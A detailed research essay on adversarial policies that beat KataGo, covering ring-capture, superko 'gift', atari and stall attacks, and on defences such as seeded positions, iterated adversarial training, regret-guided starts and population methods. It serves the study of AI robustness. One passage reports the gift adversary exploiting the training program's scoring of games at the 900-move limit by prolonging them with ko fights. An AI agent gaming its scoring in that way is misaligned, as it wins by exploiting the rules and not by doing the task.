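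Both experiments are consistent with a network's design affecting how often it misjudges rings, but neither design removed the error. The hybrid's advantage may not carry over to KataGo. In a 10-block residual network, convolutions carry information a distance of about 20 points, which may not be enough to get around a large ring. Transformer blocks remove this limit, but the June 2022 KataGo network, with 40 blocks and global pooling, doesn't have it either and still fails.

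### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues conclude from the transformer experiment that self-play is a likely remaining cause. They suggest that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. The network could then get stuck with a method of judging groups that fails on rings. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious and say the cause could instead be deep learning in general.

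The residual network in Ju and colleagues' study is evidence against the stronger form of this claim, although they did not design it as a test of self-play. It misjudged rings badly despite never having trained on a self-play game, so the flaw does not require self-play data. Endangered rings are rare in both human games and self-play. If Wu's estimate holds for Tygem, fewer than 1,000 of the million games contained one.

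This finding also helps separate two problems with self-play data, rare positions and misleading game results. Highly ranked human players seldom overlook that a ring can be captured, so the results of their games should mostly reflect the ring's true state. The network still failed, which suggests that rarity alone can cause the error. In KataGo's training, misleading results may have made the error harder to correct.

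This evidence comes from only one small network and 24 positions, and the network may have failed because its convolutions don't reach far enough, a problem KataGo doesn't share. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a large network, one on human games and the other on an equal number of self-play games, then test both on the same rings.

Self-play is a better explanation for why the flaw lasted. A network that learns from a fixed collection of games can't correct an error that those games don't reveal. KataGo generated its own games and could in principle have found the attack, but both sides had the same blind spot, so nothing led either side to try it.

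Architecture and self-play could also reinforce each other. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that can't recognise rings in general but can learn to defend against them in a particular corner. If an opponent builds rings in the upper left, the network learns to defend there. When the opponent switches to the upper right, the network adapts again but loses what it learned about the upper left. The two could cycle through the four corners forever. This is a thought experiment, but it shows why evidence for one cause need not count against the other.

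Rarity has the broadest support of the proposed causes. The error appears in both convolutional networks and transformers, and both in networks that learned from self-play and in those that learned from people. Wu also reported that KataGo's predictions for many ring positions changed dramatically within two months of starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from such positions. The existing network could therefore represent better judgements than it had learned, though Wu noted that some kinds of rings were harder to learn than others.

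Rarity explains why the training games did not correct the error, but not why the networks consistently rate doomed rings as safe. Repeated counting would explain the direction of the error, and it fits the tests in which a single stone makes the difference. But none of these experiments measured a count inside a network. The eye version of the hypothesis can be tested without looking inside. A network that counts eyes repeatedly should be badly wrong about rings with one eye and much more accurate about rings with none, because adding zero repeatedly still gives zero.

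## Training KataGo against the attacks

If KataGo misjudges rings because they are rare in its training games, the simplest repair is to add more of them. KataGo's developers have done this since December 2022, after which the original adversary almost never won. But Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat later versions of the repaired network, mostly by capturing a ring again. They also tried alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo against it for nine rounds, but a new adversary could still beat the resulting network in much the same way.

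### Starting self-play games from rings

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions modelled on the adversary's attack instead of from the empty board. Both sides then played on as usual, and the rules decided the result. Go players online kept finding other kinds of rings of stones that fooled the program, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Some of the positions contrast rings that differ in their liberties or eyes, so a network can't get them all right by treating every ring as dead.

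This took very few games that started from a ring. The names of KataGo's network files include the number of stored positions each network was trained on, which grew by about 266 million between the last network without seeded rings and a network from May 2023. The totals on KataGo's training site work out to about 50 stored positions per game, so the increase corresponds to roughly 5.4 million games. At a share of 0.08%, about 4,300 of them would have started from a ring, or somewhat more if the share had already begun to rise.

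Such a small number could matter partly because seeded games begin with the danger already on the board. An ordinary search can then reach the capture within a few moves, so the results are more likely to reflect the true state of the ring than in normal self-play. Once the value head evaluates late positions roughly correctly, searches from earlier positions also return better estimates.

The May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. With search it hardly lost. Wang and colleagues then used an adaptive attack, training the adversary against the defended network itself for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Testing only against the original adversary would have made the repair look almost complete.

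### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on seeded games for a year. To encourage a new strategy, they started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings. After another 1,697 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits they estimate this network needs to be superhuman. They call it the gift adversary because KataGo repeatedly gives it two stones for nothing.

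The trick depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. The invented example below shows four stages, with the edge of the board along the lower row. Black (X) is the adversary and White (O) is KataGo.

```
 1. before     2. White adds   3. Black takes   4. White retakes
               a stone         two stones       one stone

 X X X O O     X X X O O       X X X O O        X X X O O
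 X . O . O     X O O . O       X . . X O        X . O . O
```

Suppose Black's group has one eye elsewhere and needs a second here to live. On board 1 it can't get one, because if Black plays on the left empty point, White connects on the right one. The group would stay dead if White left the position alone, but White adds a stone on the left. The two white stones now share a single liberty, and Black captures both by playing there.

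White wants to retake Black's capturing stone, but the superko rule forbids it because it would restore board 1 exactly. Unless White has a threat that Black must answer, Black next plays in the middle and still has an eye on the left side, so the group has two eyes and lives. Even without superko, White would have gained nothing from the extra stone, because the exchange would only have led back to the starting position.

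The rule here is positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board. Under situational superko, which also considers whose turn it is, White could retake the stone, because it was White's turn the first time board 1 occurred and would be Black's turn the second time.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reaches 98% by move 24, and the first hundred moves look fairly ordinary. The adversary then plays stones into KataGo's territory, including at moves 117 and 127, that KataGo should eventually capture. KataGo makes its first gift at move 206. The gift is harmless at that point, and KataGo makes more there and on the left side. At move 263 the adversary forms an eye at the top, after which another gift would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo makes that gift at move 344. The adversary captures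 the two stones, KataGo can't retake, and move 347 completes the second eye. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left and loses the game.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the points where superko forbids a move. On board 1, however, a white stone still occupies the middle point, so the input can't mark that point until after the capture. Wu examined the network's outputs and reported in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, that the predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The network seemed not to have learned that the rule mattered there.

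His best guess is that the network overgeneralises. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but they are harmless there because the moves usually come in a different order and superko plays no role. The gift attack therefore exploits a rare exception to a familiar pattern, whereas a large endangered ring is itself unfamiliar. A network can ignore superko and still fit nearly all of its examples of the gift shape, and the few examples where superko matters hardly affect the average loss.

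According to Wu, both the policy head and the value head miss the tactic behind the gift attack, which is only two or three moves deep. Extra search should therefore help more against gifts than against rings, where the last chance to escape can come many moves before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo with a ring, also won with the gift attack, but only when KataGo played without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not offer the gift.

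At one point in its training, the gift adversary was using ko fights to prolong many of its games to the 900-move limit. The training program scored these games from the unfinished board, so the adversary could win from a position it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began counting such games as losses, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. They then penalized these games more heavily than ordinary losses, and the share fell to zero.

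### More rings in 2023 and 2024

A second adversary showed that the December 2023 network still misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues started with the version that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, repeatedly updating its opponent to KataGo's latest network. This "continuous adversary" beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits.

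The adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect it had to specialise because the seeded games had left fewer kinds of rings that worked against KataGo. In one game at 65,536 visits, KataGo loosely surrounded the inner group by move 98, and the adversary completed its usual shape at move 122. KataGo could still have saved the ring by making a connection at move 210, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring seven moves later.

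In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new adversaries to the seeded games. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's, which took several hundred million training steps to decline after the first seeded games.

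Tseng and colleagues then beat the May 2024 network with only 293 GPU-days of further training, again starting from the adversary trained against the May 2023 network. The new adversary, called the big adversary because it builds larger, elongated rings, won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training. It had trained against KataGo at no more than 1,024 visits, so the attack carried over to much deeper searches.

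The 27% and 56% win rates at 65,536 visits come from different adversaries, so the rise does not show that the extra seeded games made KataGo easier to beat. The big adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, more than the continuous adversary's 27%, so the earlier figure understated that network's weakness.

Pelrine replicated both ring attacks against KataGo's December 2023 network. He failed more than twenty times with the continuous attack before winning at 512 visits. In the winning game, he threatened to cut off part of the ring with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture that part, then played elsewhere when it could still have saved the rest. The big attack was easier, and he won at 4,096 visits after two failures. Against an earlier KataGo network, he had won at 100,000 visits.

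### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The seeded positions had all come from known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the search for new attacks with iterated adversarial training, in which the victim learns to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learns to beat the improved victim. They started with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated the cycle nine times. The victim and adversary after round $n$ are called $v_n$ and $a_n$.

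During each round of defence, 18% of the victim's training games were against a fixed copy of the previous adversary, more than 200 times KataGo's initial share of 0.08%. The other 82% were ordinary self-play games, which helped the victim keep its general strength. In trial runs, using much more adversary data often made the network considerably weaker against a copy of itself, while with much less it learned the defence more slowly.

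The games against the adversary began on an empty board. This is less efficient than starting from a ring, because most of each game is preparation, but nobody has to write positions by hand.

The victims learned quickly. In the first round, the win rate against the original adversary levelled off after 14 of the 61 GPU-days of training. With 16 or more visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, partly because the training data still included the games from every previous round. Yet the victims rarely won every game, even against an opponent that played very poorly overall. Throughout the last round, $v_9$ won about 97% of its training games against $a_8$ at 300 visits.

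The adversaries found this much harder:

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Overall, attack took about 18 times as much compute as defence. The ratio depends partly on how Tseng and colleagues ran the experiment. They used about 420 GPU-days of the fourth attack to train against an intermediate version of the victim, a step they later thought they could have skipped. But they stopped the attacks in rounds five to eight while the victims were still using at most 64 visits, and stronger attacks would have taken more compute.

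These early stops also weaken the test of the defence. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own victims when the victims used 16 or more visits. The next victims therefore learned to resist fairly weak opponents, and nine rounds of strong attacks might have produced a better defence.

The last adversary, $a_9$, won 59% of its games against $v_9$ at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits. It also beat every earlier victim, including those that had resisted their own adversaries, so Tseng and colleagues doubt that those victims were any more robust.

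All nine adversaries captured rings, but they set them up in different ways. The first placed a small living group inside and led the victim to make an eye in its ring. The second used a very large inner group. Some of the middle adversaries first claimed an area and let the victim invade it, and the invasion cut off the stones that became the inner group. Later ones put kos inside the ring, and $a_9$ settled on a small diamond of stones. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against the others, but the victims had to learn to defend against each one separately.

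The defence also weakened the network somewhat in ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the undefended June 2022 network beat $v_9$ in 66% of their games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. This is smaller than the gain from doubling the program's speed, which KataGo's training site puts at roughly 150 to 250 points. Part of the loss may come from other changes to the training, since Tseng and colleagues switched off KataGo's handicap games, rule variations and several other features to simplify the experiment.

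### Two new attacks on the final victim

An adversary trained in every round might succeed because it has played each successive version of the victim. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries only against $v_9$.

The atari adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary. Including that version's training, its training took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the compute counted for $v_9$. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It won 13% without any search of its own.

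Although it had not begun with a ring strategy, it learned one that uses bamboo joints. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points:

```
 X . X
 X . X
```

The shape is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other. The adversary gets $v_9$ to build a large ring that includes several of these joints. In a game on *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring has formed by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring with stones, many of them in atari, and finally threatens to split a joint. The normal reply is to connect, but that fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the entire ring on its next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in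 atari.

The other new opponent, the stall adversary, was trained starting from the original adversary and took only 211 more GPU-days to reach a 91% win rate against $v_9$ at 512 visits. It opens by passing several times. When it does this as Black, $v_9$ could pass too and win at once because of komi, but a KataGo setting prevents $v_9$ from doing so. With that setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think an adversary trained without the setting would probably have learned another way to capture a ring.

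Neither attack worked well against deep search. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won 4% of its games and the stall adversary won 5%, and both had stopped improving. The original adversary had won 94% at the same setting after 1,206 GPU-days of training, but against a KataGo network whose only protection was the rule against early passing. So the nine rounds made $v_9$ harder to attack from scratch at high visits, though $a_9$ shows that strong attacks still exist at those visit counts.

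### Three tests of robustness

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness because a single win rate would hide these differences.

An agent is human-robust only if a person of ordinary skill could not do much better by taking over from it at any point in the game.

Training-compute robustness measures how much compute an attacker needs. For a program $\pi$, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\alpha}\,\{\,c(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

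where $c(\alpha)$ is the compute needed to train the adversary $\alpha$, which may use no more compute per move than $\pi$. With $p = 0.5$, this is the lowest training cost of an adversary that wins at least half its games. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on $R_p$. Dividing by the compute used to train $\pi$ gives a relative measure. At $p = 0.5$ this is at most 1, because an attacker could repeat the victim's own training and get a program that wins half the time.

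Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly extra search reduces the adversary's wins. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues gave each victim increasing numbers of search visits and played it against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. If the victim needs more search to beat an adversary than to beat this copy, it has a weakness that search corrects unusually slowly.

The table gives each adversary's win rate and its training compute as a share of its victim's. A dash marks an omitted setting.

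| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (undefended) | original | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| May 2023 | retrained original | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 | continuous | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | big | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| $v_9$ | $a_9$ | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
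| $v_9$ | atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| $v_9$ | stall | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

Both defences fail the human test, since an amateur could answer these attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring, keeping the two gift stones, or not filling the ring's last liberties. Playing better on average doesn't help them pass, because the test is about the moments when the program goes wrong.

Measured by how much training compute its attacker used, $v_9$ is the most robust network at 4,096 visits, where $a_9$ used 26% as much compute as its victim. The seeded networks lost most of their games to adversaries that used 13% and 9% as much compute as their victims. At 512 visits, $v_9$ loses this advantage because the atari adversary needed only 5%.

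Both compute totals used to calculate the 26% include every adversary up to $a_8$, which both sides needed. The total for $v_9$ also includes KataGo's original training and the nine rounds of defence. An attacker who already had $a_8$ would have needed only the 1,005 GPU-days for the last round, less than 4% of the victim's total.

In the inference test, the same defence can look strong or weak depending on the attack. Raising a network from 512 to 4,096 visits doubles its search three times. If each doubling adds 150 to 250 Elo points, the network should beat its 512-visit copy in about 93% to 99% of games. But at 4,096 visits, the December 2023 network won only 35% of games against the continuous adversary. Against $a_9$, $v_9$ won only 41% at that setting, but against the atari adversary the same increase in search raised its win rate from 19% to 96%.

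### Are attacks becoming harder?

Several results suggest that the defended agents are harder to beat. The atari and stall attacks did not carry over to deep search as the original attack had, and the continuous adversary relied on one narrow shape. Pelrine needed more attempts or a weaker search to win than in his first games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences raise the compute needed for a successful attack.

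The record for KataGo's seeded positions is less clear. The third retraining of a ring adversary, against the May 2024 network, took 293 GPU-days, while the previous two took 1,155 and 1,098. These figures don't support the idea that each repair increases the compute needed for the next attack, but they don't prove that KataGo had become easier to attack either. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary learned slowly because it faced a long series of opponents and had happened on a shape that was difficult to improve.

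The compute needed to train an adversary is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The stall adversary started from that strategy but still failed at high visit counts, which surprised the researchers. A training run that stops improving is therefore weak evidence that no attack requiring less compute exists.

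The evidence is more consistent on whether the defences generalise. The networks learned to resist the attacks they had seen, often with very little compute, but changing the shape or size of the ring was enough to beat them again. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The 18-to-1 ratio is an obstacle to this plan because a developer has to find each attack before training against it, and finding an attack takes more compute than learning to resist it.

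Hand-written positions avoid much of that work, since a person can compose a new kind of ring without training an adversary, but there are many kinds to cover. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists features that change how a ring fight should go. They include whether the ring has a large eye, a small one or none, whether the inner group is alive, dead or unsettled, whether the ring's stones are connected solidly or loosely, whether the ring is racing an outside group for liberties, and whether there are kos. These five features allow 72 combinations, before counting the size of the ring, its place on the board or the liberties of each group.

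Wu points out that capturing races in ordinary Go are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. Too little of that knowledge seems to carry over to rings. He expects an adversary to find one or two of the many remaining flaws more or less by chance and then exploit those, because its training doesn't reward finding others once it is winning. On this view, the ring an adversary settles on is weak evidence of how many other kinds would work.

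Both readings can therefore be correct. The defences removed some of the easiest attacks, so finding the remaining ones can take more compute, especially at high visit counts. But neither defence enabled the network to judge rings in general, and an attacker needs only one kind of ring that still works.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was the last and strongest 18-block KataGo network as of June 2024. KataGo's first 28-block network, a larger design, came out the same month. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger networks because their modified version of KataGo would have needed extra work to run them.

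Volunteers have contributed more than 93 million training games, according to KataGo's training site. In March 2026, the site released a new 28-block network that a contributor called hzy had trained with a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Most of the network's training data came from KataGo's public games, so it probably learned from seeded rings too. In April, the site released a 40-block network with three times as many channels per layer as the June 2022 network, and KataGo began using it to generate self-play games.

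KataGo has also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells analysis with these networks, and its announcement does not mention rings. Using a transformer does not guarantee that a network avoids the flaw, since the one that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to ring attacks.

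The training site's list of updates describes the new networks mainly by their size, speed and strength, and does not mention cyclic groups. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they can't show how the new networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them. The May 2024 network was also stronger than its predecessors in ordinary play, but at 4,096 visits it lost three quarters of its games to an adversary with a six-block network.

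## Changing which positions and opponents self-play meets

The seeded rings and the nine rounds of adversarial training both depended on known attacks. Other methods widen the training data without needing one, either by starting self-play games from different positions or by giving the program opponents other than itself. If these methods worked well enough, a developer could remove a blind spot before anyone exploited it.

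### One odd move at a time

KataGo's training games already include some variety, as Wu's paper describes. On a 19×19 board, the program samples the first moves of each game, about 14 on average, from the policy head's probabilities. In the 5% of games with a highly unusual opening, it branches off after about nine moves. It picks 3 to 10 moves at random, has the network evaluate each once, and plays the one that looks best. Then it adjusts komi to make the game fair and plays on normally.

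The branches that start from 2.5% of positions are shorter. The alternative move usually comes from the policy head, but in 5% of cases the program picks it completely at random. Most branches stop after that one move, so the value head learns from the search's estimate instead of the result of a finished game. If the search misjudges the position, the label contains the same mistake.

KataGo also makes its search look harder at unlikely moves. Wu noticed that a good move proposed by the random noise could look bad at its first evaluation and never get another visit. During training, any move that the search has tried at the root therefore gets a minimum number of visits:

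$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

Here $P$ is the move's probability after the noise is added and $N$ is the total number of visits so far. With a probability of 1% and 600 visits, the minimum is about 3 visits. This is enough to correct a mistaken low initial evaluation, but a move that starts a plan lasting dozens of turns would probably still be rated poorly.

Wu expected most of this variety to have little effect on KataGo's overall strength, and it evidently did not reveal the ring attack during training.

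### Adding an opening by hand

The flying dagger, the corner opening that gave the transformer trouble, is full of traps. Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote in *Flying dagger tesujis* that some of its lines can be outright blind spots for programs "if trained without aid".

According to the release notes for KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the data used to set up self-play came from human games and other outside sources. Some of it supplied starting positions, which put the pattern on the board. The rest supplied "hints", positions in which the search had to examine a particular unexpected move more deeply because the policy head would otherwise skip it. KataGo still generated all the games itself, and the hinted move could turn out to be bad.

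The notes express only a hope that the new networks understand the opening much better. They also say the networks may be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely come up there. A developer who judged such a repair only by games between KataGo networks could therefore reject a useful one, because those games would show the lost strength but rarely test the newly learned shapes.

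The transformer lost to the professional Ryan Li in this opening, and he agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch. *Vision transformer* reports that the program's play gave him a chance to start it again at move 11. He did not take it, and the program won.

### A week on one problem

In 2019 a Jane Street blog post described a more intensive version of the same idea. It named two known weaknesses of Go programs: large fights across the board and blind spots for particular unusual shapes. Both occur in the 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed, and early choices in it can matter a hundred moves later. Earlier programs failed at it almost completely.

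KataGo trained on this problem for a week, starting from a network about as strong as ELF OpenGo. About 70% of the self-play games began somewhere in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. Of the games on the problem, one in six began at its initial position, and the others began from variations that people had analysed or that KataGo preferred. The developers gave KataGo no human opinions about which moves were best. They set komi to the value KataGo estimated to be fair at the time, so an error of a point or two could decide the game. They also gave extra weight to positions where the policy head and the search differed most.

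By the end, the network's evaluations changed with differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It had found most of the surprising moves known to human analysts, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves along the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo evaluated White as ahead by 1 or 2. Some of its evaluations were still far off, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

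The run used up to 28 V100 GPUs for seven days, or 196 GPU-days, compared with about 500 for the whole 19-day run that produced the starting network. This is a lot of computing for one problem, and what a network learned did not reliably carry over even to other positions within it. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) describes several later networks that an enthusiast trained on the same problem. One of the site's authors found that two moves in a known sequence could be swapped. The network had apparently seen little of the swapped order in training, and about half of a series of self-play games from there contained mistakes. Searching with more visits did not reliably reduce the mistakes. A network trained further with those games did far better but still made some errors.

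Practice on the neglected positions helped each time, which supports the idea that rarity in self-play is a cause of blind spots, but the improvement can be narrow. In each case people already knew which positions to target, because they started from a difficult opening or a famous problem.

### Restarting from an archive

A program can also choose its own starting positions. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, proposed Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of positions from earlier games. Each new game starts from the normal starting position with a fixed probability, and otherwise from an archived position chosen uniformly at random. The program then plays on as AlphaZero would, with the usual random choices over the first few moves.

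Trudeau and Bowling tested two archives, one of positions that occurred in self-play games and one of positions that the search examined, including those that neither side entered. They expected Go-Exploit to benefit from making random choices throughout the game, whereas AlphaZero makes most of them near the start. They also expected its shorter games to give the value head more independent results from the same amount of play.

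In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero and became stronger, both against reference opponents and in direct matches. It also learned faster than an agent that used KataGo's method of choosing starting positions. These comparisons measure ordinary playing strength, not resistance to an adversary trained against the agent.

Picking evenly from an archive does not favour rare positions. In the earlier invented example, a pattern appeared in one in a million self-play positions. An archive of visited positions would contain it in about the same proportion, so roughly one restart in a million would begin with the pattern. The archive of searched positions covers a somewhat wider range, but the policy head still guides the search. Neither archive is likely to contain a trap that requires dozens of moves the program rates as pointless.

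### Positions where the evaluation was wrong

Tsai and colleagues give priority to positions that the agent misjudged. After a game with result $z$, they calculate a number called regret for each position $s_t$:

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2$$

$V(s_i)$ is the value the search gave the move it chose at $s_i$, and $T$ marks the end of the game. Regret is an average, so it is high when the program stayed wrong about the result from $s_t$ onwards and low when it corrected itself a move later.

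The search also examines positions that no game reaches, and these have no result. Tsai and colleagues added two outputs to the network, one that ranks positions by their likely regret and one that estimates its size. Ranking is the easier task because nearly all positions have regret close to zero. The method then works as follows:

1. From each game and its search trees, take the position with the highest ranking.
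2. Put it in a buffer of 100 positions if there is room or if its regret exceeds the lowest one there.
3. Start half of all games from the buffer, choosing positions with probability proportional to $R^{10}$.
4. After each such game, replace the stored regret with the average of its old value and the new one.

The tenth power makes the choice very selective. A position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to come up.

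Tsai and colleagues trained small networks on three games and matched them against existing programs. In Hex, the players try to connect opposite sides of the board.

| Game and opponent | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit | Regret-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go, early KataGo networks | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello, Ludii | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex, MoHex | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

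They also rated the agents by their results against an AlphaZero network from halfway through training. The regret-guided agents ended an average of 77 Elo points above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit was ahead early in training but ended below AlphaZero in Go and Hex, even though it did better than AlphaZero against the outside programs. Part of this could be chance, since each method had only two runs, but it is still a reason not to rely on ratings from games against a closely related network.

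The most relevant test began with a 15-block network that was already strong at 9×9 Go and won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. Its win rate was 70.2% after another 40 rounds of ordinary training and 69.2% after training with Go-Exploit. Training with regret-guided starts raised it to 78.2%, using about a tenth of the computing used to train the original network. Ordinary self-play had almost stopped improving the agent, but the agent still had errors that it could find and correct by itself.

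One of these errors occurred in a position that the buffer often selected, where White could win only by forming a seki in the corner. White's win rate from this position against an AlphaZero agent rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds. In a second position with the same structure, it rose from 47% to 85%, so the improvement was not limited to the first position.

### Errors that both sides share

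Regret depends on the results of self-play, so an error goes unnoticed if neither side exploits it. In the invented pattern, the attacker could capture a large group but did so only 5% of the time, and the network rated the defender's position at +0.90. Suppose the search's estimate stays at +0.90 until nearly the end. If the attacker misses the capture, the regret is (0.90 − 1)², or 0.01, and the method ignores the position. If the attacker finds it, the regret is (0.90 + 1)², or 3.61, which is well above the 0.655 average for positions entering the buffer in 9×9 Go, so the position would be added.

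The program still has to find the capture again. If the next three games from this position miss it, the stored regret falls to about 0.46, and other positions may replace this one. If the program still finds the capture in only 5% of games, the chance of three misses in a row is 86%. The method should work better when games restart just before the capture, where a search can find it almost every time. The program could then learn the trap backwards from its end.

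Captured rings should stand out by this measure, because KataGo's estimate often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture. If self-play produces even a few of these captures, regret-guided selection could turn them into thousands of training games, but it can't produce the first capture.

Tsai and colleagues did not train an adversary against their agents. Their Go experiments also used a 9×9 board, while the original adversary forms rings only on boards 12×12 or larger. A direct test would be to continue training a KataGo network on 19×19 with regret-guided starts and no seeded rings, then train a new adversary against it.

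### A population of opponents

An opponent with a different aim might produce the first capture even if self-play never does. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents that had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent first learned to beat a fixed copy of the protagonist, then the protagonist learned to beat all the opponents, and training kept alternating between these two phases.

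In Go, the opponents' phase would be much the same as victim-play. If any opponent learned to capture rings, rings would appear in KataGo's training games without anyone having to recognise the attack. However, each opponent trains for as long as the protagonist, so the method takes $n+1$ times as much training as a single agent.

Czempin and Gleave tested the method in two simple games, training new adversaries after the protagonist was finished. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. An adversary could beat a self-play agent after, on average, less than 60% as many training steps as that agent had used. It needed almost twice as many steps against a protagonist trained with 80 opponents, but this defence used 81 times as much training. Adversaries that trained for longer still beat the protagonists on average.

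The results were better in Simple Push, where one agent knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other must infer it from its opponent's movements. Training against just two opponents made the protagonist much harder to exploit, and using up to 16 brought no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a handful.

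Go probably has many more. Training the June 2022 network took an estimated 15,881 V100 GPU-days. If each opponent took as much, the total would be about 48,000 GPU-days with two opponents and almost 1.3 million with 80. Even then, several opponents could learn the same kind of ring, because nothing in this method makes them learn different strategies. Czempin and Gleave propose training them to be as different as possible, which might reduce the number needed.

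### Mixtures and leagues

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more systematic method for choosing opponents. It keeps a collection of strategies, plays them against each other and records the results in a table. It then finds an equilibrium mixture of these strategies, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats.

Suppose the collection contains KataGo and the ring adversary. The adversary wins 97% of their games, so the equilibrium mixture consists of the adversary alone. A new agent trained only to beat it might learn to defend rings but play worse Go than KataGo. The next table could look like this, with invented figures except for KataGo's result against the adversary:

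| Average result against | KataGo | Adversary | New defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 0 | −0.94 | +0.80 |
| Adversary | +0.94 | 0 | −1.00 |
| New defender | −0.80 | +1.00 | 0 |

This is a form of rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium mixture is about 36% KataGo, 29% adversary and 34% defender, and each has an average payoff of zero against it. To beat this mixture, the next agent must do well against both strong ordinary play and ring attacks, so PSRO keeps the program from forgetting how to play against either.

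The main drawback is the compute needed to train each new strategy. In the nine rounds of attack and defence by Tseng and colleagues, the attacks alone took 5,114 GPU-days. Their procedure resembles PSRO but trained each adversary only against the latest victim, so it gives indirect evidence of how much compute PSRO would need and how well it would work. The defended networks usually still beat earlier adversaries when they used some search, so forgetting was not their main problem. They lost to new kinds of rings, and a better mixture of old opponents would not obviously prevent that.

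AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained a large population of agents with different aims, called a league. Some agents, called exploiters, trained to beat the current main agents. Past agents stayed in the league, so the main agents had to keep playing against strategies that had beaten them. In Go, an exploiter could discover rings the way the original adversary did.

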